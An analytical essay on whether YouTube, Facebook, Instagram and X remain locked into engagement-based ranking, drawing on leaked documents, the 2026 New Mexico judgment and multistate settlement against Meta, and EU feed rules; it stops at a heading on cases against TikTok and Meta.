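YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and X have all changed what their ranking systems reward after admitting that something was wrong. If their objectives were very strongly locked in, these changes should have failed or made little difference. Under weaker lock-in, companies could change whatever they liked as long as engagement held up, and the lock-in would be visible only when a change threatened to lower engagement.

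Much of the evidence comes from interested parties. Companies publicize their successes, while leaked documents and lawsuits tend to contain their failures.

### YouTube's three objectives

According to YouTube's own history of its recommender, views dropped 20% as soon as the company added watch time to the system in 2012, but it kept the change.

That is a large loss, but in a metric YouTube had decided to stop pursuing. Watch time is also an engagement measure, and probably a better guide to advertising revenue than clicks. So the episode shows that a company can replace its objective even when the old metric falls sharply, but not that it will give up engagement.

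Watch time also counted time that viewers didn't value, such as, in one engineer's example, late nights spent on random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most people don't answer, so a model predicts the rating each viewer would give. YouTube keeps some real answers out of the training data to check the predictions.

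Using these survey ratings was a real departure because they gave YouTube a ranking signal other than engagement. But YouTube hasn't said how much weight they get relative to watch time, and its public fact sheet lists them alongside click rates and average viewing time. Axios' *Clean your feed* (March 2026) described the site as "flooded with engagement bait and AI-generated content", so the surveys evidently don't keep all such content out.

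In January 2019, YouTube (2019) announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* explains the method. Up to nine outside evaluators judge a video, with doctors assessing medical claims, and models trained on their judgements review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. After more than 30 changes, Americans were spending 70% less time watching recommended videos of these kinds from channels they didn't subscribe to.

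YouTube's 70% figure leaves out viewing that came from subscriptions, searches and links on other sites, and YouTube defined the category and did the counting itself. Outside audits reached similar but less favorable conclusions. Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot and Hany Farid collected about 8 million recommendations over 15 months and found that conspiracy videos became roughly 70% less common by spring 2019, then partly rebounded, ending about 40% below their earlier level. They collected the recommendations without logging in, so their data doesn't include personalized ones. Annie Chen and colleagues tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020 and found that YouTube rarely recommended extremist channels to people who didn't already follow such channels. They had no data from before 2019, so they couldn't tell whether the new policy was the reason.

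YouTube can't have lost much from the policy. In December 2019 the company said that borderline videos and harmful misinformation made up a fraction of 1% of American viewing. If the share was as high as 1%, and all of it came from the recommendations that YouTube had cut by 70%, the share before the cut would have been about 3.3%, so YouTube lost at most about 2.3% of viewing. The true loss was presumably far smaller, because people watch something else instead. Demoting tabloid-style videos, which YouTube began doing in 2015, even raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. Many advertisers also refuse to appear beside borderline videos.

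YouTube has therefore overruled engagement for some kinds of video, and apparently for years. It just hasn't had to pay much to do so.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told users that Facebook would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which he said research had found to be worse for well-being. He expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall.

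Leaked documents show that the company also acted because staff feared that users would eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been posting less about their own lives for years. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes internal documents showing that the company drew up its plan quickly that December. The two motives are compatible, and an employee expressed both in a training video quoted by Hagey and Horwitz. The employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

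Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. It gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Before multipliers, a family photo with 100 likes, 20 hearts and five long comments would score 350 points, and a political post with 20 likes, 30 angry faces and 40 long comments would score 1,370. To give the two posts equal scores, Facebook would have needed multipliers almost four times as high for the photo as for the political post.

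This change affected more than the weights, because MSI was also a measure of success for the people who built the feed.

Facebook accepted a loss on one engagement measure, viewing time, for a gain on another, daily users. Zuckerberg told investors in early 2018 that showing fewer viral videos had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per daily user. But in tests that August, the new ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users, which Hagey and Horwitz describe as all-important to the company.

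The benefits to users were mixed. According to one memo, people found posts from close connections more trustworthy and meaningful. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many thought their feeds had got worse. Other researchers at the company found that misinformation, toxicity and violence were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the new system rewarded heavily, and political parties and publishers were already adapting to it.

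Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change wasn't the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization and that Facebook had a team working to limit this. Both points are fair, but neither is evidence against the narrower finding that this change had made the feed worse.

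Facebook kept its emphasis on interaction for years, but it reversed its retreat from video in 2021, when it brought short videos back as Reels to compete with TikTok.

### The fixes Facebook accepted and refused

Facebook's staff proposed many repairs, and what happened to them is better evidence about lock-in than the 2018 change itself.

Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, reported that Facebook had given emoji reactions, including the angry face, extra weight in its ranking and so pushed provocative posts into people's feeds. The Cato Institute objected that users chose "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the extra weight mostly promoted posts that people loved. That is right about the total effect, but the weight also promoted posts that drew mostly anger, and Facebook's own data scientists found that those were disproportionately likely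 to contain misinformation or toxic content.

Facebook cut the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. According to the internal documents behind the Washington Post report, users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook didn't fall. The company had kept a harmful weight for about three years, even though removing it apparently wouldn't have reduced activity. That looks more like indecision, or a mistaken fear that activity would fall, than like lock-in.

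Facebook also changed how it used "downstream MSI", a prediction of how people further along a chain of reshares would react to a post. The system used this alongside its prediction of the viewer's own reaction, which favoured posts likely to go viral. Early tests found that giving downstream MSI less weight for civic and health posts limited the spread of false ones, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

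Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. In an April 2020 memo, she reported that he was open to testing it but didn't think Facebook could apply it broadly. She wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This is only one manager's record of a meeting, but it is very direct evidence of entrenchment. Zuckerberg had heard about the flaw and had the power to fix it, but he made the fix conditional on engagement. Facebook had introduced MSI citing well-being, and two years later the company treated a possible fall in MSI as a reason not to repair the damage the metric was doing.

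In November 2020, the New York Times described an even clearer test. Facebook had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", trained a model to predict their answers, and demoted the posts it predicted users would call bad. People saw fewer objectionable posts but also opened Facebook less often. The results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", according to an internal summary. The team then tried a weaker demotion. This left more of the bad posts in the feed but didn't reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

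The two versions used the same survey-based signal and differed mainly in strength, which makes this the best natural comparison available. The Times didn't report how much visits fell, so it's unclear whether Facebook was extremely protective of engagement and reacted to a tiny drop, or reacted to a large drop as many companies would have.

Fear of a political backlash could block even a reform that didn't reduce engagement. *Facebook likes extreme content* summarizes earlier proposals to deal with "superusers", the most active commenters and sharers, who spread a disproportionate amount of misinformation. Managers rejected or weakened the proposals, partly because they feared lower profits and partly because they didn't want to seem to be muzzling conservatives.

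### Emergency measures for the 2020 election

Facebook's temporary changes around the 2020 election showed how much the company could do at short notice. Bagchi and colleagues linked the changes to a drop in views of untrustworthy news. One change gave more weight to Facebook's internal scores of publishers' quality, which moved established news organizations up. Some employees asked to keep it, but Facebook reversed it in December, and an executive said the company had never planned to make such measures permanent.

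Frances Haugen, the former employee who leaked many of the internal documents, said Facebook had turned off its safeguards after the election to put growth ahead of safety. The company replied that the measures were blunt and also held back many legitimate posts. It said it had kept some of the measures, such as no longer recommending political groups.

Haugen's explanation is plausible but unproven, because nobody outside Facebook knows how much the measures reduced engagement. The company's explanation is also plausible, since a filter's benefits might outweigh its mistakes in the week of a disputed election but not at other times.

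### Four years with less politics

Facebook began testing a feed with less political content in February 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. That August it said it would give less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. The company told Fox Business that the tests were based on "research and feedback". Backstrom, a senior Facebook executive, said publicly that the downsides of using engagement to rank sensitive subjects such as politics outweighed the benefits.

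Facebook also tried a much stronger change, demoting posts on sensitive subjects as far as possible. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023, again from internal documents, that Zuckerberg and the board had chosen this approach. In tests, views of high-quality news sources fell more than views of less trusted ones. Users disliked the result, complained more about misinformation, and gave less through Facebook's charity fundraisers. Zuckerberg dropped the plan in mid-2022 and kept gentler changes. By then, politics made up less than 3% of what people viewed in the feed, down from 6% around the 2020 election.

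In January 2025 Meta reversed the policy. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, called it "a pretty blunt approach" and said Facebook would treat civic posts from accounts people follow more like any other posts, ranking them with signals such as likes and views. Zuckerberg said users had begun asking for politics again. Meta published no data to support this. It announced the change two weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration, together with the end of its American fact-checking programme.

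The new administration seems to explain the timing of the reversal better than lock-in does. The reversal did make engagement signals the main basis for ranking political posts again, as lock-in would predict. But politics had been only about 6% of views even at its peak, so the change could hardly have added much engagement.

### Instagram's hidden like counts

In 2019 Instagram began hiding like counts on other people's posts, first in Canada and then for some users in other countries. In May 2021 it made hidden counts an option rather than the default, explaining that some people liked the change and others used the counts to see what was popular. According to a leaked slide about the test, prepared for Zuckerberg in 2020, "we didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures". The Wall Street Journal reported that executives still recommended launching the change because parents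 and the press would like it.

The states that sued Meta in 2023 allege that hiding like counts did reduce negative social comparison in tests, and that Meta still declined to hide them by default. Both accounts may be accurate, since people can compare themselves with others a little less without feeling measurably better overall. If the leaked slide is right, though, Meta gave up very little by making the feature optional. Like counts became hidden by default for American teenagers only through the 2026 settlement.

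### X and "unregretted" time

After buying Twitter in 2022, Elon Musk said its goal should be to maximize "unregretted" user time. In January 2025 he wrote that the site was pushing too much negativity, which increased total user time but not unregretted time.

X's published formulas contain no measure of regret. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale counted 22 predicted actions in the May 2026 version, and the closest to regret are muting, blocking, reporting and pressing "not interested".

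X has raised the penalty for "not interested" at least four times since August, but relative to likes, the penalty is now slightly smaller than it was in the summer. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) gives starting weights of −43.2 for "not interested" and 0.5 for a like, so the penalty was equal to 86.4 likes. Mick's December figures of −55.72 and 0.708 make it equal to 78.7. The penalty grew by 29%, while the weight of a like grew by 42%. The weights for muting (−58.8), blocking (−31.2) and reporting (−234) are the same in both lists.

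Other changes appear to move the ranking towards what users would choose for themselves. In *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, Hutchinson (2026) reported the July boost for posts from people who follow each other and remarked that it "seems like it shouldn't have been needed". X also seems to be learning what its own weights encourage. In August a copied link was worth 20 points, as much as 40 likes. Mick found that by December the code named a check for "copy link bait", aimed at posts that ask people to copy the link.

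X has written a stronger measure but has not switched it on. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post drew more than seven reposts per 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. The code labels this pattern "negativity". A high ratio of reposts to likes is a crude sign of negativity, since people also repost useful warnings that they wouldn't "like".

In October Musk turned to better predictions of reading and viewing time. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* described this as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies, but Musk had earlier said that negativity could inflate the time users spend.

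In a statement to Social Media Today's readers about its August release, X said it wanted people to be able to judge for themselves "whether the system is fair". X has published far more of its formula than its rivals, but it has not published figures on how its changes affected time spent, return visits or regret. Its penalties and boosts are also only months old, so it is too early to say which will last.

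### Do companies undo the changes that cost them engagement?

Six of these changes have a reported effect on engagement and a known outcome.

| Change | Reported effect on engagement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube adds watch time (2012) | Views fell 20%; watch time became the new target | Kept |
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos (from 2015) | Watch time rose 0.5% | Kept |
| Facebook favours interaction over video (2018) | Time fell; daily users mostly rose | Interaction stayed; short video returned |
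| Facebook strongly demotes posts "bad for the world" | Fewer visits | Dropped after testing |
| Facebook demotes the same kind of posts weakly | No loss | Approved |
| Facebook sets the angry face to zero (2020) | No loss | Kept |

Of the six changes, only one was dropped outright, and it was also the only one that lowered engagement without raising another number the company cared about. That match would occur by chance one time in six, so the table alone is very weak evidence that the two are linked. Lower engagement on one measure wasn't enough to get a change dropped. YouTube accepted fewer views, and Facebook less viewing time, when they expected something more valuable to the business in return. Meta's experiment with fewer notifications fits the same pattern, since use fell at first but recovered within a year.

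The pattern could also be a result of how these cases became public. Companies announce reforms that they kept and that cost little, while whistleblowers leak memos about reforms that managers rejected because of the cost. If a company quietly accepted a permanent loss, neither announcements nor leaks would reveal it, although a company would probably want to publicize such a decision.

Stepanov's memo avoids this problem because it records the rule Zuckerberg applied, so outsiders don't have to infer it from a handful of results. The former Meta data scientist who testified about break reminders said managers at Instagram used much the same rule.

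These companies' actions, however, are hard to reconcile with strong lock-in. YouTube changed its main objective, later added survey ratings, and has demoted borderline videos since 2019. Facebook replaced its managers' success measure within weeks, and for about four years it gave engagement less weight when ranking political content. Not all of the abandoned reforms fit the theory either. Facebook's most drastic demotion of politics failed partly because it hurt high-quality news sources the most and users disliked it.

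Some of the refusals also rested on guesses about how much engagement would fall. Facebook's staff argued for years about the angry face before finding that nobody used the site less without it. When Zuckerberg set his condition for the wider change to reshares, Facebook had not yet tested how that change would affect engagement.

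## What did American courts order after finding harm?

A court can order a company to change its feed even if the change lowers engagement. American courts had several chances to do so in 2026. In March, a Los Angeles jury returned a $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube. The trial judge refused to overturn it, and the case went to appeal. The same month, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta, and in August Meta agreed to pay nearly all the states up to $18 billion. Meta can still rank teenagers' feeds by predicted engagement unless a teenager or parent chooses otherwise.

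The $6 million Los Angeles award is small for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta earned that much from operations about every 35 minutes, before the legal charge. But the August settlement doesn't end the lawsuits by individuals and school districts (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*), and a thousand verdicts of that size would total $6 billion. Damages can make a design expensive, but they compensate for past harm and leave the company to decide what to change. To dictate how a feed works, a court needs an injunction, an order about future conduct.

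### Suing over the design instead of the posts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from most liability for content that others post. If a video on Instagram encourages a girl to starve herself, her family will usually lose a lawsuit that blames Meta for publishing it. Plaintiffs have therefore argued that the companies' own design decisions caused the harm.

Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court explained in *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) that courts tell these claims apart by asking whether the duty the company allegedly broke comes from its role as a publisher. If it does, Section 230 blocks the claim.

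He relied on rulings from other courts. In 2021 a federal appeals court let a lawsuit proceed against Snapchat over a filter that displayed users' speed and, together with the app's rewards, encouraged dangerous behaviour. In 2025 Nevada's highest court let a claim proceed that TikTok had designed its app to keep children on it for as long as possible, because the claim rested on a duty to provide a reasonably safe app. Another federal appeals court went further in 2024, in a case about a ten-year-old who died after TikTok's algorithm promoted a "Blackout Challenge" video to her. The judges treated the algorithm's recommendations as TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 didn't cover them.

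That argument gets plaintiffs past Section 230 but may raise a problem under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through court orders. If a ranked feed is the company's own expression, ordering the company to rank it differently may be unconstitutional. Meta (2025) invoked the First Amendment against California's restrictions on personalized feeds, and stressed that its services let billions of people discuss politics, public health and social issues.

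Plaintiffs have a stronger case against features that work the same way whatever the posts contain. A notification at 3 a.m., for example, can wake a teenager whatever it is about. A ranking algorithm is harder to separate from the content of posts because its purpose is to choose some posts over others.

### What New Mexico proved

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in 2023 and won on two claims. A jury decided the first, under the state's Unfair Practices Act. It had to estimate how many people under 18 had used Meta's platforms but wouldn't have if they had been properly informed of the risks. The jury settled on 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. For comparison, about 195,000 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 were using Instagram each month in early 2024.

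Biedscheid heard the other claim without a jury. On August 6, 2026, he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right held by the general public. Earlier nuisance cases in the state involved contaminated groundwater and a noisy dance hall. Meta argued that its platforms were private services, but Biedscheid found that the harm spread to schools, hospitals and the police. He accepted that more American teenagers used YouTube (73%) and TikTok (57%) every day than Instagram (50%), but held Meta liable for its part in a nuisance that others had helped create.

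Meta compared the case to one against a polluting factory, where a court may order the owner to stop the emissions and repair the damage but may not obstruct production. Biedscheid accepted the analogy, and it shaped his ruling. He treated the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. The analogy probably helped Meta, because it makes the ranking algorithm part of the machinery of production, which a court may not obstruct.

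The judgment is good evidence on whether the people in charge knew of the flaw, which is the first test of lock-in. Biedscheid found that Meta had knowingly designed its platforms to maximize engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers. He cited testimony about a 2018 internal report that described autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications as "addictive-like". A 2023 internal presentation noted that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". Narayanan, who testified as an expert on algorithms, said Meta could instead give more weight to safety and well-being, ask users more often what they value, and measure long-term value.

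The finding that Meta significantly contributed to a youth mental health crisis rests on weaker evidence. Biedscheid accepted an expert's estimate that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they wouldn't have had without social media. The expert reviewed published research and adjusted survey data for other factors. Allcott and colleagues found this kind of method unreliable. The estimate also covers the effects of social media as a whole, not engagement ranking alone.

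### What the judge ordered

Meta must pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year plan. Biedscheid cut it to five years and made further reductions because other companies shared responsibility.

He also ordered changes for users under 18 in New Mexico. Meta must stop most push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them, and limit each teenager to a combined 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram. He said he had largely adopted Meta's own proposals on addiction and problematic use, so Meta presumably considered them workable.

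The cap of 90 hours a month works out to about three hours a day, so it affects only heavy users. According to the state's evidence, the top 1% of New Mexico teenagers by time on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day on it. A teenager at that rate would reach the cap on the 19th day of the month. But a teenager who spent two and a half hours a day on Instagram, all of it late at night, would never reach it.

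One of the orders restricts a recommender system by barring Meta from recommending teenagers' accounts to adults who aren't connected to them. In an internal test from 2019, 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. Biedscheid considered such recommendations the most significant source of harm from sexual exploitation. He was therefore willing to control which people an algorithm recommends, but not how it ranks posts.

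The obligations last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Biedscheid refused to appoint a monitor because the state's plan would have let that person decide what to measure, what level was satisfactory and what Meta had to change. Instead, Meta must report to the court twice a year.

### Why he left the algorithm alone

The state also wanted limits on endless scrolling, autoplay and the algorithm. Biedscheid agreed that these features and like counts facilitate addictive or problematic use by teenagers, and that recommendations can create harmful feedback loops. But he refused to order changes to endless scrolling, autoplay or the algorithm (judgment, paragraphs 160 to 173).

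The judge thought it would be inequitable to restrict Meta when its competitors use the same features and weren't in court. He wrote that such an order could make Meta's platforms less viable, and that rules for a whole industry should come from legislatures or regulators. Elsewhere in the judgment, he predicted that strict age checks on Meta alone would merely send users to other platforms.

Here a judge has adopted the companies' argument from competition, but it seems too strong for an order that covers only New Mexico. Even if each of the state's 195,000 teenage Instagram users earned Meta ten times its worldwide average of 19 cents a day, together they would bring in about $136 million a year, or roughly 0.05% of Meta's advertising revenue at its latest quarterly rate. Losing some of that would not threaten Meta's viability. The argument would be stronger if other states copied the order,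 or if the order mainly pushed New Mexico's teenagers to TikTok without helping them.

Biedscheid also objected that the state's requests about the algorithm were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He compared granting them to putting a factory into receivership to stop its pollution. A court would indeed struggle to decide whether Meta had given enough weight to "well-being", but it can set numerical targets for an automated system. Biedscheid himself ordered Meta to improve its rate of detecting new child sexual abuse material by at least 5% within five years. A similar order for the feed might set a target for how often teenagers report seeing posts that make them feel worse, which Instagram has already measured in surveys. An order to offer a chronological feed would be even easier to check.

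He would have had legal objections even to a precise order. Endless scrolling, autoplay and recommendations directly affect how users encounter other people's posts, so he thought restricting them could violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. Notifications and like counts have less to do with content.

Under the judgment, therefore, Section 230 didn't protect Meta from liability for its design, but it helped to protect parts of that design from a court order. These rulings may be consistent, because a court can hold a company responsible for harm and still lack the power to impose a particular remedy. But Biedscheid's choice of remedies is open to question. He didn't explain why a cap of 90 hours a month, which eventually cuts a teenager off from every post on both platforms, raised less of a free speech problem than turning off autoplay.

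Biedscheid ordered education instead of changes to the algorithm. Teenagers will see a banner with links to safety information at least once a week, and new teenage users will get daily screens for their first 30 days on topics such as how to reset their recommendations. Although he had found that Meta's pursuit of engagement harmed teenagers, he added that these weren't meant to be "engagement damaging warnings".

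### Meta's settlement with the states

A trial of claims by four other states opened in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026. A week later, according to Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026), the states showed a Meta employee a slide from a 2023 presentation on government regulation that read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." The employee, who co-wrote the presentation, said he didn't remember writing it. Meta settled the next morning, denying liability and admitting no wrongdoing.

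Meta (2026) lists 48 participating states, including Texas, which announced its own agreement. Florida and New Mexico are not on the list. The main terms for users under 18 resemble the New Mexico order but go further in several places.

| | New Mexico judgment | Multistate settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook and Instagram combined | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit |
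| Access at night | No block | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts it |
| Notifications | Mostly off at night and in school hours | Mostly off at night and in school hours |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Hidden by default |
| Endless scrolling | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Autoplay | Unchanged | Can be turned off |
| Personalized feed | Unchanged | Can be turned off |
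| Outside oversight | None beyond the court and the state | Independent auditor |
| Duration | 5 years | Mostly 10 years |

Teenagers will also get a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Messaging is exempt from the time limit and the night block, so a teenager who has used up the two hours can still reach friends. This makes it easier to leave the feed for the day, which is sensible if fear of missing out keeps many young people there.

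The non-personalized feed is the only one of these terms that replaces engagement ranking. AEI, a free-market think tank, describes the feed as chronological. Teenagers have to choose it, though Meta must remind them of the option from time to time. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that parents can make it the default and can also turn autoplay off by default. Texas got similar terms, including the optional chronological feed, according to Axios' *Texas gets $1 billion in landmark Meta settlement* (2026).

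Instagram's experience with "Take a Break" suggests that few teenagers will choose the new feed themselves. The reminders may help, and some parents will set the feed for their children. But Meta could satisfy the settlement even if nearly every teenager stayed on the engagement-ranked feed.

The time limit is likely to have more effect, because a teenager can't dismiss it. Meta will lose some viewing time for at least five years, a loss it is accepting to end a lawsuit. But the limit doesn't change the ranking system's objective, so Meta can still choose posts to maximize engagement within the two hours.

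Child-safety advocates wanted the settlement to do more. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that it relied too heavily on parental controls instead of confronting "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving". Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out that it leaves endless scrolling in place. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance was more positive and said young people had demanded controls like these for years.

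Jain is probably right that the default matters more than the option. But a non-personalized feed may also lose the rules that demote harmful posts, as Facebook's chronological feed did in the 2020 experiment, so it isn't automatically safer. A better default for teenagers might keep those rules and drop only the engagement predictions, but the settlement doesn't offer that choice.

### Who checks, and what has taken effect

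The auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and data, and will review compliance every year for five years. Most of the agreement's terms last ten years. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the auditor reports to a committee of state attorneys general, and the public gets summaries. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations aren't otherwise binding.

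Jeff Allen, of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, expects the full reports to remain confidential, which would prevent parents from judging the platforms for themselves. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety manager who testified for the states, wants "effectiveness obligations" backed by independent measurement of harm. His criticism is a good one, because Meta could provide every required feature without making teenagers better off. The settlement does create a foundation to study teenagers' well-being, using data from people who consent.

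The federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, approved the deal on the day Meta announced it, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026). Her approval made Meta's first payment due by September 26, 2026, and later payments due every January 15, PPC Land reported. But a state gets no money until a court enters that state's version of the judgment.

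The California Attorney General's office promised the product changes "within months" in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), but Meta has a year to build a system that can distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults. The limits depend on that system because they won't apply to a 15-year-old whom Meta mistakes for an adult.

### Why the published totals differ

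News reports and officials have put the settlement at $16.7 billion, $17.1 billion and $18 billion. Most of the difference arises because Meta included Texas in its total and the other attorneys general did not. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Texas would receive over $1 billion under its separate agreement. The states' figures below come from the District of Columbia's attorney general, as reported by Fortune (2026).

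| | Guaranteed | Depends on rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| States' figures, without Texas | $12.1 billion | $5.0 billion | $17.1 billion |
| Meta's figures, with Texas | $12.7 billion | $5.3 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Difference | $0.6 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.9 billion |

The difference is close to the amount Texas announced, allowing for rounding. It also suggests that about a third of the Texas money depends on Meta's rivals.

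The $16.7 billion figure probably leaves out claims over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that improperly obtained millions of Facebook users' data. News From The States reported that Meta also agreed to pay $459.3 million over those claims. Adding that to $16.7 billion gives just under $17.2 billion, which matches the states' total if the lower figure was rounded up.

The guaranteed $12.7 billion, spread over ten years, averages $1.27 billion a year, or about 0.5% of Meta's annual advertising revenue at its latest quarterly rate. Fortune (2026) reported that lawyers for the states had signalled a more realistic target of roughly $200 billion at trial. The states might have won far less, or nothing, and a trial followed by appeals could have delayed any change for years. Still, the payments alone give Meta little reason to change its objective.

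### The terms that depend on TikTok and YouTube

Meta will pay the remaining $5.3 billion in full only if both TikTok and YouTube adopt similar limits and make matching payments. Each company's payment would trigger half of Meta's. If both adopt the limits, Meta's night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the time limit and night block will last ten years instead of five.

The daily limit would also change from two hours on Facebook and Instagram combined to one hour on each. California's attorney general describes this as halving the limit, but a teenager who splits the time equally between the two apps would lose nothing, while one who uses only Instagram would lose an hour a day. The Instagram-only group is probably much larger, because only 20% of American teenagers use Facebook daily.

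Meta argues for these conditions by saying that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". The measurements from the antitrust case support this, at least when an app becomes unavailable, and each company would lose less under a common limit than by acting alone.

The incentives for TikTok and YouTube are less helpful. Neither had joined the deal when Meta announced it. A company that stays out keeps its $5.3 billion and may gain teenagers who have used up their two hours on Instagram. But the states can still sue it, and they now have a financial reason to do so. If both companies paid, the states would collect $10.6 billion from them and another $5.3 billion from Meta.

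Clay Calvert, a technology policy fellow at AEI, called the settlement "a clear off-ramp" from future lawsuits by state attorneys general. He said TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, might object to the design changes or the price, and that the choice was a business decision for them. Applying the terms to these companies raises a fairness problem, because neither negotiated them and no court has found that their feeds need these particular changes. Biedscheid's reluctance to redesign a feed applies even more to companies that weren't part of the case.

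Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee who now campaigns for child safety, agreed with Meta that the industry needs a common standard but asked "why it took a courtroom to get Meta there". Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, which campaigns to protect children from technology companies, argued that by asking a court to approve these protections, Meta had admitted that law enforcers can regulate its design. That overstates the legal effect, because a company can agree to terms that a court might have no power to impose. But other companies will find it harder to claim that such limits are technically impossible.

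According to Bansal and Hendrix, the settlement text says Meta's stricter limits apply only if Snap, the owner of Snapchat, also accepts equivalent obligations, although Meta's announcement mentions only TikTok and YouTube. The condition could lapse if a similar new app attracted at least 5 million teenagers for at least 30 minutes a day over four consecutive months. Even if the rivals don't settle or volunteer, the condition is met if state or federal law imposes equivalent obligations on them.

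## Have laws on feeds changed what they optimize?

Judge Biedscheid thought legislatures and regulators should write the rules for the whole industry. Since 2022 the European Union, China, Australia and some American states have adopted laws on recommender systems or on who may use them. As far as is publicly known, no law has made a large platform stop ranking adults' default feeds mainly by engagement, and most of these laws don't try to.

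| What the law governs | Examples | Effect on the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | EU Digital Services Act, Article 27; China's register of algorithms | None directly |
| A right to switch personalization off | Digital Services Act, Article 38; China's 2022 rules | Only for users who switch, and not always then |
| Duties to assess and reduce risk | Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Possible, if a regulator insists |
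| Restrictions on designs | California's and New York's laws on feeds for minors; the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act | Indirect, through personalization or features such as autoplay |
| Who may use the service | Australia's minimum age of 16 | None |

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms in the EU since August 2023. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions which criteria most affect their recommendations, and why. If a platform offers several ways to order a feed, users must be able to switch between them from the feed itself. A company can comply with the disclosure rule by stating that it predicts what each user will engage with, without publishing its weights.

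The other three articles cover only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 38 requires these services to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. A feed that ranked entirely by engagement would still comply if it showed everyone the same videos, such as the day's most-liked. TikTok's non-personalized feed is quite close to that, since it shows videos that are popular locally and around the world. A feed that ranked posts by each user's predicted survey answers would not count as the required alternative, even if users much preferred it.

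Facebook and Instagram offered a chronological feed to satisfy Article 38, but it was hard to find, and the apps went back to the personalized feed when users closed them or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ruled that this design broke the act. It gave Meta two weeks to make the chronological feed easy to reach and to remember each user's choice, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it was late, up to €5 million. Meta's advertising business earned that maximum in less than 15 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Meta said it would appeal, arguing that the European Commission, the EU's executive, should decide such questions rather than national courts.

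The order applied only to Dutch users and didn't change the default. There seem to be no public figures on how many people use the chronological feed, as with the EU's opt-outs generally.

Only Articles 34 and 35 can affect what feeds optimize by default. Article 34 requires platforms to assess at least once a year whether their design, including their algorithms, poses risks to, for example, elections, children or users' mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks, and lists changing recommender systems as one possible measure. But neither article specifies how a safe feed should rank posts, so the Commission has to show, one company at a time, that the measures were inadequate.

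### The cases against TikTok and Meta

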